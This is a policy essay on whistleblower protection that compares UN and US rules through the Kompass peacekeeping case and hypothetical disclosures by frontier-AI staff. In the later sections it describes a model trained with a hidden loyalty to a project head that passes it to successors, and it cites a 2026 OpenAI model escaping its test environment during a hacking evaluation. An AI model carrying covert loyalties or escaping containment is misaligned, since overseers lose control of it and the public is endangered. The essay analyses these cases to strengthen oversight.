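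### The request to resign, and the suspension

Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein became High Commissioner for Human Rights in September 2014. In 2005 he had written the UN's main report on sexual abuse by peacekeepers, but he also believed that his office had a problem with leaks. In October 2014 the office asked OIOS, the UN's investigators, to examine whether Kompass had passed confidential information about a different matter to another government.

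On 6 March 2015 Zeid learned that Kompass had given the notes to France. Four days later he heard that OIOS would probably find the earlier accusation unsubstantiated. On 12 March the Deputy High Commissioner told Kompass that Zeid wanted him to resign, and Kompass refused. Kompass later said she had told him that the head of UN peacekeeping also wanted him to resign. Both officials denied this, and the panel found nothing to support his claim.

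Zeid held a meeting about Kompass's conduct on 20 March, during a retreat for senior UN officials in Turin. Ban's chief of staff had helped arrange it, and the head of OIOS and the director of the Ethics Office attended. Both also came to a second meeting on 8 April. The next day Zeid asked OIOS for a formal investigation, and its head opened one within hours. The director of the Ethics Office didn't yet know this and was still recommending that someone ask Kompass for more details.

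The UN suspended Kompass on full pay on 17 April, officially to preserve evidence and prevent interference with the investigation. Yet Zeid had asked for the suspension a week earlier and wanted it delayed until he returned from a trip.

Kompass applied to the UN Dispute Tribunal on 29 April, the day *The Guardian* broke the story. Judge Thomas Laker ruled for him on 5 May. The United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Order on an Application for Suspension of Action* (2015) gives two main reasons. The acting head of the UN's Geneva office made the decision to suspend him, but probably had no authority to suspend human rights staff. The suspension also made little sense as a way to protect evidence. Kompass had known since 12 March that he was in trouble, so he had already had five weeks to destroy evidence, and he could still contact witnesses from home.

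The UN had argued that Kompass supervised potential witnesses, and that the human rights officer feared "problems" because of this. The concern was reasonable, but Laker found no indication that Kompass meant to interfere. The UN withdrew the suspension on 14 May.

Kompass had a ruling 18 days after his suspension, much faster than in the cases in earlier sections. But it was an interim ruling based on serious doubts about whether the suspension was lawful, and Laker did not decide his lawyers' claim that the UN was punishing Kompass for refusing to resign.

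In July Kompass asked the tribunal to halt the OIOS investigation as well, and this time he lost. Laker wrote in the United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Order on a Motion for Interim Measures* (2015) that opening an investigation is only a preliminary step, which staff generally can't challenge. He thought there might be an exception for an obvious and fundamental flaw, but he found no such flaw. He accepted that the head of OIOS had departed from normal practice by opening the case herself. She said the matter was politically sensitive, and the UN's lawyers also cited the media attention. Laker considered this reasonable enough, given the press coverage.

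The dates don't support the part about the media. She opened the investigation on 9 April, and the first press report came on 29 April, according to the panel's chronology. The UN also told the tribunal in July that the investigation was nearly complete, but it went on for another six months.

### Which officials the panel blamed

The panel had to decide whether any senior official had abused their authority. To find abuse, it required both a seriously improper use of a position, not just poor judgement, and harm to a person or the organisation. In December 2015 it found that three officials had abused their authority.

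| Official | What the panel criticised | Abuse of authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the mission's human rights section | Obscured the allegations and did not act to protect the children | Yes |
| Head of the mission | Took no effective action despite repeated warnings | Yes |
| Head of OIOS | Attended both meetings, then opened the investigation on her own | Yes |
| High Commissioner for Human Rights | Assumed that Kompass had a selfish motive and pressed for an investigation | No |
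| Ban's chief of staff | Helped to arrange the Turin meeting | No |
| Director of the Ethics Office | Attended both meetings | No |
| Head of UN peacekeeping | Let troops accused of serious abuses join the UN mission | No |
| Senior officer in Ban's office | Falsely confirmed that he had told the Deputy Secretary-General about the allegations | No finding |

The panel's December finding about the head of OIOS concerned the same conduct that Laker had declined to review in July, when Kompass needed help. OIOS normally screens a complaint first, and the director of investigations then decides whether to pursue it. The panel found that the head of OIOS had bypassed this process only a few times, two of them in matters concerning Kompass. She had also failed to ask obvious questions, such as why anyone would call the handover a leak when France had formally thanked him for it. Laker and the panel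 did not quite contradict each other, because he was deciding whether a court could intervene at such an early stage, while the panel could examine the whole affair.

The panel also criticised Zeid's "single-minded determination" to pursue Kompass. The meetings Zeid convened put the independence of OIOS and the Ethics Office at risk. OIOS had to be impartial because it might investigate Kompass, and the Ethics Office because it would have had to rule on any retaliation claim he made.

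Still, the panel cleared Zeid of abusing his authority, partly because the officials he approached were of similar rank and could be expected to act independently. That is a fair reason not to hold him personally responsible, but it is less reassuring about the system, because the panel also found that the head of OIOS had not preserved her office's independence. The panel's reason for clearing the Ethics Office's director is weaker. It noted that Kompass never asked her office for protection, so no conflict of interest had arisen. But he would have had to ask an office whose director had attended two meetings about his conduct.

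### The children's names

The UN's best argument against Kompass was that he had left the children's names in the document. Its lawyers told the tribunal that the notes identified alleged child victims and the staff who had interviewed them. Naming the children put them in real danger, because the accused soldiers belonged to a force operating near the camp where they lived. UN policy also calls for staff to get a person's informed consent before sharing confidential information about them.

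The panel answered that staff may share confidential information with a government that needs to know it. It also noted that many UN officials knew by early August 2014 that France had the names, and none of them moved the children or checked on their safety. UNICEF treated the disclosure as a "procedural mistake". A local organisation working for UNICEF had spent a total of two hours with nine children in July 2014. UNICEF did not locate the children and arrange housing and proper medical care for them until May 2015, after the press reports. The panel therefore thought it "disingenuous" for the UN, in March 2015, to treat the disclosure as misconduct.

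This is strong evidence that concern for the children did not drive the case against Kompass, but it doesn't show that the handover was safe. Officials who neglected the children could easily have neglected a real danger to them too. The panel partly accepted this. Kompass had only a spoken promise of confidentiality, and the panel said he should have obtained formal assurances, such as a written undertaking. He could perhaps also have given France a redacted version first and the names once he had that undertaking, though this would have taken longer.

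The engineer with the altered test scores could face a similar choice. The logs that prove her case might also contain instructions for making a biological weapon, so a careful report would separate the evidence of tampering from those instructions wherever possible.

### How the two investigations ended

Ban published the panel's report on 17 December 2015 and promised to review its recommendations urgently, according to UN News' *Ban vows to act quickly after report finds UN failed to respond* (2015). Gaye had already resigned in August. OIOS cleared Kompass in January 2016, nine months after opening the investigation.

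In June 2016 Kompass announced that he was leaving the UN. He complained that officials who had abused their authority had gone unpunished, and that nobody in the hierarchy had expressed regret for how they had treated him. He returned to the Swedish foreign service.

French prosecutors concluded that the evidence was insufficient, and investigating judges dismissed the criminal case in January 2018 without a trial. The dismissal doesn't prove that the children's accounts were false. The children had no forensic medical examination when they first spoke to the UN, and French authorities interviewed them about a year later, in June 2015. An earlier investigation might have produced better evidence, though nobody can say whether it would have led to convictions.

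### Was he a whistleblower?

Kompass was clearly a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, but it is much less clear whether he was one under the UN's rules, and he did not rely on them. According to the Deputy High Commissioner, he warned her when they met on 12 March that the public would not like to see the UN treat a whistleblower this way. But in his written statement later that month, he argued that he had simply been doing his job.

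The panel agreed with Kompass that he had not misused his position. His job description included holding informal meetings with governments, and UN human rights staff around the world said they regularly passed information to officials this way. The panel also considered the view of some of his colleagues, who insisted that he had no authority to share such a report, least of all with the names left in.

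This defence helped clear his name but gave him no protection during the investigation. A credible retaliation claim could have won him the Ethics Office's support for suspending the measures against him, and would have shifted the burden of proof to the UN.

He might well have lost such a claim, however. French diplomats were not among the UN's internal recipients, so he would have needed the narrow exception for outside reports. To qualify, he would have had to show why he could not use the internal channels, but he had gone to the French before he told his own supervisor. The policy in force before 2017 also may not have covered wrongdoing by soldiers outside UN command.

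Kompass's two possible defences also conflicted. He could describe the handover as routine diplomacy to show that he had done nothing unusual, or as a report of misconduct to claim protection. The American rule on reports made in the normal course of duty would have made this choice easier, although he would still have had to justify going outside the organisation.

### The case under the four tests

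*Access* depended on personal contacts. The human rights officer knew someone in Geneva, and Kompass knew the French deputy ambassador. Both found someone who would listen, but neither used a channel designed for reporting misconduct.

The allegations moved faster outside the UN than inside it. Kompass spoke to the French 65 days after the first interview with a child, and French investigators were in Bangui nine days later. The official route was still failing in August, when the Deputy High Commissioner's staff passed the allegations to Ban's office and an officer there confirmed that he had told the Deputy Secretary-General, when he had not.

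Kompass kept his salary, and the tribunal soon got him back to work, but protection came too late to spare him the process, which lasted about ten months from the request that he resign to his clearance. A junior colleague who watched this would have had good reason to stay quiet, even knowing that he eventually won.

*Correction* was incomplete. France, unlike the UN mission, took the allegations seriously at once. But the children did not receive proper care until the following May, and no French soldier stood trial.

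### How far the case applies to other insiders

Kompass was in an unusually strong position. He was a director with long experience, and meeting diplomats was part of his work. He had lawyers, press coverage and a national diplomatic service that would take him back. Few engineers on an AI project would have jobs that let them brief a foreign government. Their position would be closer to that of the human rights officer in Bangui, who was on a temporary assignment, had the evidence first-hand, and could get it out only by bypassing her boss.

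France was also an unusual recipient because the accused were its own soldiers. Under the usual peacekeeping arrangements, only the country that sends the troops can prosecute them, so France was the right place to send the evidence, though it also had a motive to cover up the scandal. To its credit, France acted quickly, but another government might have warned the suspects or looked for the source of the report. A member state of a joint AI project could have the same mixed motives if its own laboratory had changed the test scores.

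The notes were confidential under UN rules but were not a state secret. Kompass risked his job and his reputation, but there is no record of anyone suggesting that he be prosecuted. A US intelligence employee who gave classified test logs to a French diplomat could face charges under the Espionage Act, even if the logs proved that a dangerous model was in use.

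## What protects people who work on frontier AI today, and what would secrecy take away?

If the engineer worked for a private AI company, her test logs would be trade secrets, not state secrets. She could lawfully give them in confidence to a government agency if she suspected that the company had broken the law. Most people who build frontier models are in roughly this position today, many of them in California, and a national or joint project would have to recruit from this group. Their protection has a large gap because it mostly covers reports of lawbreaking, and few laws yet govern frontier AI.

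### The OpenAI exit agreements

In 2024 the best-known obstacle to speaking out was an agreement that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign. It barred them for life from criticising the company or even revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there on governance and forecasting, refused to sign when he left. He stood to lose about $1.7 million to $2 million, roughly 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders.

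Vox published the terms in May 2024. OpenAI then promised not to cancel anyone's equity, dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement and released most former employees from it. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to set up anonymous reporting. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws could not help them much, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were still legal.

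OpenAI's retreat was voluntary. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that another company could still propose similar terms, and that the threat of a lawsuit can deter people even if the company might lose.

### What state law covers

The most important protection for people who work on frontier AI is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the Institute for Law & AI. It bars a company from punishing an employee for reporting a breach of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or to someone in the company who can deal with it. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law. If the company fires her within 90 days of her report, California law presumes retaliation until the company offers evidence of another reason. To win, the company must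 then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway, the same demanding standard that applies at the UN.

LawAI illustrates the gap with an example close to the engineer's case. A company releases a model even though tests show that, with a little manipulation, it can give someone very effective help with a biological weapon. Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports this unless the release breaks some law.

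California partly closed this gap with SB 53, a law on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, including help with a biological weapon. Employees can report such a danger, or a breach of SB 53, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company.

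Late amendments narrowed whom the law protects, as Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An early draft also covered contractors, but the final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer qualifies because her job is to test for dangerous abilities, but a colleague who came across the altered scores while repairing a database probably would not.

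SB 53 may still protect that colleague indirectly. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the company published the altered scores, it probably broke SB 53, and section 1102.5 then protects any employee who reports the breach. If the false summary stayed inside the company, the colleague's protection is less certain. Employees outside the safety teams who see a danger that breaks no rule have the least protection.

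New York and Illinois have wider general laws. In New York, an employee can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the activity causing it is legal, though she must normally try to tell her employer before going to a public body. LawAI describes a similar standard in Illinois, based on a good-faith belief in the danger. Neither state requires a risk of 50 casualties or limits this protection to safety staff. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names only New York as an exception to the usual focus on lawbreaking and seems to overlook Illinois.

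Both states have also passed frontier AI laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027 according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The drafters of RAISE appear to have dropped a whistleblower section before the legislature passed it, so staff in New York would rely on the general law. The general law will probably also matter more than SB 315 to someone who reports a danger in Illinois. The new laws still help a little, because they give developers duties, and an employee can report a breach.

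### Reports under the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has extended the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Employees can report inside the company or to a public authority, and the European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. According to Ganz and Koch's *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), the Directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. It also protects reports to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. Ganz and Koch call protection for reports to the press unprecedented in the US, although ordinary federal employees already have it for unclassified evidence.

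An employee in Europe must still report a breach of the AI Act to be protected. This is less restrictive for the most capable models, because the Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignored a model's failure on a biological-weapons safety test might well be breaking the Act.

Staff of a secret European programme could fall outside both the EU AI Act and the EU Whistleblower Directive. The Act does not apply to AI systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Directive leaves the protection of classified information to national law.

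### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bill in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties that would give AI staff across the US a common protection. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers employees and independent contractors, including former ones, who report:

- a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
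- a lapse in security that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI

The bill's clause on dangers would make the biggest difference. Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during an evaluation of its hacking ability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them. Under the bill, they would not have needed to identify a law that OpenAI was breaking.

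Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. A report of the altered scores should be protected, since it concerns an identifiable danger from a model already in use. The engineer could take it to a regulator, law enforcement, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, or a manager with authority to act, but not to the press or a campaign group.

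If her employer retaliated, she would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The remedies would include getting her old job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that covers her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully prevent a protected report.

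Some supporters of the bill have criticised the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the company's inadequate response, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any token measure. They probably overstate the burden, because the bill protects an employee who reasonably believes that the conduct qualifies, even if she is wrong. The phrase could still hurt someone who reports early. If she went to Congress the day after a failed test, the company could reply that it had not had time to respond.

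Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to mention equity explicitly, because courts have not settled whether a whistleblower can recover unvested shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. Neither version had become law when they wrote in late August.

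The Great American AI Act would protect fewer kinds of report than Grassley's bill, though the remedies in its section 113 closely resemble that bill's. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes protection only for people who report a violation of federal AI law, and does not mention dangers that break no law.

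For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. In its *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), Trahan's office presented this as a way to raise the leading state whistleblower rules to a national standard. Safety staff in California could end up with less protection, because they would probably lose SB 53's cover for reporting catastrophic dangers. Contractors and employees outside the safety teams would gain some federal protection. Section 1102.5 and the general laws of New York and Illinois would survive, because the draft exempts laws of general applicability.

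In July the sponsors turned the draft's rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and left out the whistleblower section. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) lists nine sections, none of which covers whistleblowers. Obernolte had also co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill, so he may have intended to leave whistleblower protection to that bill. In August a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act was still pressing for a committee to take it up (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

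### The same engineer under different employers

By late 2026 the US government had no frontier AI project on the scale of the leading companies' projects, but its influence over those companies had grown. In June President Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new models, Roll Call reported. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In October senators proposed new reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

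Closer involvement could change the engineer's legal position even if she kept the same desk and did the same tests.

| Her position | Main protection | Who may receive the logs | Her remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of a California AI company | Labor Code § 1102.5 and SB 53 | Managers who can act, state and federal authorities | A lawsuit in state court |
| Company employee on a classified contract, outside intelligence | 41 U.S.C. § 4712 or its defence equivalent | Cleared managers, inspectors general and other cleared officials, Congress through secure channels | An inspector general's investigation, then a lawsuit in federal court |
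| Company employee on a classified intelligence contract | The intelligence reprisal bans | Cleared managers, inspectors general, the DNI, the intelligence committees by the set procedure | An inspector general's investigation, with no right to sue under the bans |
| Employee of an intelligence agency | The intelligence reprisal bans | The same recipients | The same investigation, after which her own agency usually decides |
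| Staff member of an international organisation | The organisation's own rules | Named internal offices, and outsiders in narrow circumstances | An internal tribunal |

#### On a classified contract

A government contract does not by itself weaken her position. Section 4712 of title 41 protects employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law, so on this point she could be better off than under section 1102.5. The agency's inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate, and the agency head can order the company to reinstate her. If she has no relief after 210 days, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. A separate statute gives similar rights to employees of defence contractors.

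If the logs were classified, she could no longer show them to California's attorney general, who would not normally have the necessary clearance and need to know. She also could not discuss their contents with a lawyer who lacked either.

If the customer is an intelligence agency, she also loses the protection of section 4712. Congress excluded any report that relates to an intelligence agency's activities, or that is based on something the employee discovered while working under a contract with one. Suppose she was testing a model for the NSA and found that her own company had altered the scores of its commercial version. Section 4712 would not protect her report, even if the NSA had done nothing wrong. She would have to rely on the intelligence reprisal bans.

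She might still have a claim against the company under section 1102.5, for instance if she reported a crime to a cleared inspector general. But the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the logs out of court. And if the company said it fired her because she lost her clearance, a judge could not easily examine why she lost it.

Congress is considering a bill to widen protection for contractors, which the Senate passed on 29 April 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*. The House version would explicitly protect people in "intelligence components", according to congress.wiki's page of the same name. This would narrow or remove the exclusion.

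The Energy Department's laboratories have separate rules. Companies and universities run most of them under contract, so an engineer on a national AI project at one of these laboratories might well be a contractor's employee. Under part 708 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, she could report a danger to the public or a breach of the law to the department, Congress or her employer. If her employer retaliated, she would have 90 days to complain and could get a hearing before an administrative judge in the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals, who can order the contractor to reinstate her. The judge doesn't work for the contractor, but does work for the department that funds the project. If her work was for the department's intelligence office, the intelligence rules would probably apply instead.

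A clearance also limits what she can say after she leaves. Kokotajlo could refuse OpenAI's agreement, at a price, and then criticise the company in public, though he still had to keep its confidential information secret. A cleared engineer must sign a lifelong non-disclosure agreement before she sees any classified file. The agreement does not override her right to report through lawful channels, but she could not lawfully warn the public about the altered scores while they remained classified.

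#### Inside an intelligence agency

If she joined the agency itself, she would lose the remaining state protection, because California's employment law does not bind federal agencies. Grassley's bill probably would not help her either, since it defines an employer as a person engaged in commerce or an activity affecting commerce. Both SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) exclude lawful activity of the federal government from "catastrophic risk", so a very dangerous federal project could fall outside both definitions.

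She would gain the formal route to the intelligence committees and a cleared inspector general with a legal right to the agency's records. A company employee has no equivalent, and the state official who receives the employee's report may not understand a capability test. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving such reports have technical AI expertise. She would have no equity for her employer to threaten, but it could take away her clearance.

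#### On the staff of an international organisation

A whistleblower at a body with the UN's immunity could not ordinarily sue in California's courts or use any new federal right to sue. The organisation would have to meet roughly the same standard of proof as a Californian company, but the remedy would be weaker than under Grassley's bill because the UN can usually pay a whistleblower instead of reinstating her.

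What she gains depends on whether a member state has classified the logs. If none has, the logs are confidential but not state secrets. She might then lawfully consult an outside biologist under the UN's narrow exception, and would be much less likely to be prosecuted if she misjudged its conditions. If the United States has classified them, the American restrictions could still apply to her in a job that American courts do not protect.

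Immigration status adds another risk for foreign staff. Ganz and Koch warn that a foreign employee of an American AI company can lose her visa along with her job, which makes it harder to stay and fight a retaliation case. A secret US programme would largely avoid this problem because only US citizens can normally hold a clearance. An international project would recruit staff from many countries, and their right to live near the laboratory would often depend on their jobs.

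## How would the same three disclosures fare in a US project and in an international one?

The two systems' differences are clearest when both handle the same misconduct. In case A, the one the engineer found, managers falsify a dangerous-capability test to keep to a schedule. In case B, the project's head orders staff to train a hidden loyalty to himself into the model. In case C, a government secretly obtains the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all anyone needs to copy it) or uses the model against its political opponents.

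Suppose an intelligence agency runs the US project, and several governments run the international one through a body with the UN's rules, immunity and internal courts. In the international project, no government has classified the test logs at first.

### Case A: a falsified test

In the US programme, the engineer's report would very likely be a protected disclosure, though it is a little less certain to count as an urgent concern. The text of section 3033 that PolicyRisk reproduces requires a serious or flagrant problem in an "intelligence activity of the Federal Government". Building a model for an intelligence agency probably qualifies, but her managers could still call the matter a technical disagreement about scoring. That defence would be much weaker if the project had sent the forged scores to Congress, because a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity is an urgent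 concern in its own right. However, someone who tests models seldom knows what Congress has been told.

Which part of the government the project belongs to affects who hears her disclosure first. She can always go to the intelligence community's inspector general, but staff of the National Security Agency and three other defence agencies can also go to the Pentagon's inspector general, according to Congress.wiki's copy of the law on inspectors general.

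The intelligence community's inspector general would then need the raw logs. He can subpoena a company and have a federal court enforce the subpoena, but he has to get records from government agencies by other means. So he has more legal power to obtain logs from a contractor's servers than to obtain the same logs from the agency. If the agency refuses and he has no other way to get them, he must report that to the intelligence committees.

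Few people would have a strong reason to stop this complaint. The people at fault are managers, and the head of the agency may be glad to learn that a model is unsafe, unless he set the schedule himself. He could order a new test the same day, and Congress could withhold money if he didn't. The engineer's position is worse, because if her manager retaliated, the agency would usually make the final decision on her claim.

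In the international body, her report would also qualify, either as a breach of staff rules or as wrongdoing that manifestly harms the organisation. UN Ethics Office guidance directs staff to OIOS or to the "responsible official" in their own part of the organisation. In an AI project, that official would probably be a senior person accountable for the missed deadline, so OIOS is the safer choice. Its investigators would need help to interpret the capability test, and they can only recommend action. If the project's head ignored their recommendations, the member states could put pressure on him, but no court would order a new test. If she faced retaliation for reporting, the stronger burden of proof would favour her.

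### Case B: a hidden loyalty

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how a few people with access to training could produce a model that appears to do its official job while covertly serving one person. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Anyone trying to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or reveal the plan. AI could remove that check by doing much of their work.

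They treat the people at the top as a possible insider threat. They recommend security that holds even against a developer's senior executives, and independent checks of models, training data and training code for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Harris and Harris, who favour a national project, want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group can use such a system unchecked.

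These measures would give insiders more to find, but somebody would still have to report it. Very few people would know about the order, so the head could suspect all of them. The protections Ganz and Koch recommend fit this situation well because they cover workers who refuse an unlawful order, colleagues who help a whistleblower, and anyone the employer suspects of being one.

In the US programme, the order would be an abuse of authority and probably an urgent concern. The bigger problem is proof, because the engineer might have seen only some odd training data, and the inspector general's office has already turned away one complaint as largely speculation about motives. The most revealing files might also be in a compartment she isn't cleared for. Congress dealt with part of this problem in December 2024. If she tells the intelligence community's inspector general about classified material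 that she had no authority to see, the law treats her disclosure as authorised, provided she follows the security rules in making it, but it doesn't excuse taking the files home.

The inspector general must tell the committees at once if he opens an investigation that focuses on a presidential appointee, someone the Director of National Intelligence appointed, or the head of an intelligence agency. This notice doesn't depend on security direction from the Director, so in case B Congress might hear of the investigation before it received the complaint. The Director could still forbid the investigation, but the same committees would learn of it.

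The route has two weak points. A project head who ran a contractor, or who held a more junior government post, might fall outside the list. Also, if the inspector general suspects a crime, he must report it to the Attorney General and send the Director a copy. A Director who had ordered the hidden loyalty would learn of the suspicion from that copy and could delete the training data.

The international rules fit case B better. The United Nations' January 2017 policy expressly covers reports of "any request or instruction" from a staff member to break the rules, so the engineer could report the order before anyone carried it out. But if the project's head held a position equivalent to the UN Secretary-General's, it would be unclear who could investigate him. The Ethics Office can suggest a different investigator when OIOS has a conflict of interest, but it makes the suggestion to the Secretary-General,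 who in this case would be the accused.

She would therefore have a good argument for going outside, since the head of an AI project could retrain a model and delete the data behind it within days. A member government with its own AI experts would be the obvious choice. It couldn't arrest the head while he had immunity, but the member states together could dismiss him or waive his immunity.

### Case C: a government takes the weights or misuses the model

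If a foreign government stole the weights from a US programme, the engineer and the agency would mostly want the same thing, though managers might still hide the theft out of embarrassment. Insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing leading companies' model weights, and staff at one lab joked that theirs was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Harris and Harris also recount that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. Both a serious theft and a deliberate decision to keep it from Congress should count as urgent concerns.

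Reporting the programme's own government is much harder. Suppose the White House used the model to map the private lives of opposition candidates. If agency staff ran the searches, that would be an abuse in the operation of an intelligence activity. If political aides ran a copy of the model themselves, the complaint would fit the law less well. In its opinion on the Ukraine complaint, the Office of Legal Counsel (2019), which advises the executive branch, excluded wrongdoing "outside of any intelligence activity or outside the intelligence community itself". Congress's later amendments kept the words "intelligence activity", so a cautious inspector general could still reject the complaint.

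Almost everyone who could stop that complaint would serve the President: the Director, the lawyers who assert executive privilege and the officials who control the engineer's clearance. The President could also remove the inspector general. Members of the opposition would be eager to hear the complaint, since they would be the victims, but only a willing majority could do much about it.

Suppose a member state lends an engineer to the international project and tells him to copy the weights. The UN's 2017 policy covers reports of wrongdoing "by any person", so a colleague who reported him should qualify for protection. OIOS could question the engineer but would have no power over the ministry that received the copy. The other member governments would have a strong interest in finding out, because one partner had taken what they all paid for. They could suspend that state's access but couldn't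 get the copy back.

If the state used its legitimate access against its own dissidents instead, those partners might care less, because they could call it an internal affair and some might be doing the same. The reporter would also be in more danger if she came from the accused country. The organisation's rules might save her job, but they couldn't protect her relatives at home, or her career if she was on loan from that government and had to go back.

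### How the cases compare

As far as the public record shows, nobody has reported this kind of misconduct through either system, so the ratings below are inferences from the rules and from how other complaints fared. Case C here means misuse by the US government in the US programme, and theft by one member state in the international body.

| Case and setting | Access | Passage | Protection | Correction |
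|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, US | Good | Good, unless the agency head set the schedule | Weak | Good |
| A, international | Good | Fair, but slow | Fair | Fair, mostly up to the project's head |
| B, US | Good | Fair, but weak if the Director is the accused | Weak | Fair |
| B, international | Weak inside, fair outside | Weak inside, fair outside | Weak | Fair, if enough member states agree |
| C, US | Fair | Weak | Weak | Weak without a willing majority in Congress |
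| C, international | Good | Fair | Fair, but weak for nationals of the accused state | Fair |

The US programme has the advantage when the culprits are below the top of the executive branch, because strong institutions have authority over them. It loses that advantage as the wrongdoing gets closer to the President. The international body does best when one member state has cheated the others. Its formal protections are weaker than they appear for someone who accuses its own chief, because the chief would help decide whether to grant them.

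### What a delay costs

Passage matters especially in an AI project because the technology changes while a complaint is pending. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

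The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard took at least eight months to reach even a few members of Congress. If the length of tasks that the best models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow nearly fivefold in eight months (2^(8/3.6) ≈ 4.7). A project whose newest model could do a day's work when the engineer complained would then have one that could do almost a week's work by the time anyone in Congress read about the complaint.

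The same sum works for other waits in the two systems:

| Wait | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| US urgent-concern procedure, if everyone meets the deadlines | 21 days | 1.1 times |
| Ukraine complaint, from filing to Congress | 44 days | 1.3 times |
| UN silence that lets a staff member report outside | 6 months | 3.2 times |
| Gabbard complaint, at the shorter estimate | 8 months | 4.7 times |
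| US reprisal case that uses all the main time limits | 540 days | About 30 times |

The last row is the least certain because it extends the trend over a year and a half. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would put the eight-month factor between about 4.1 and 5.5. The horizon estimates were much less certain, but the factor doesn't depend on the starting horizon.

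The benchmark may not track useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. If Naam is right, the factor of 4.7 overstates how much more a project's models could do in practice after eight months. Even a much smaller factor would usually mean the project had a new model.

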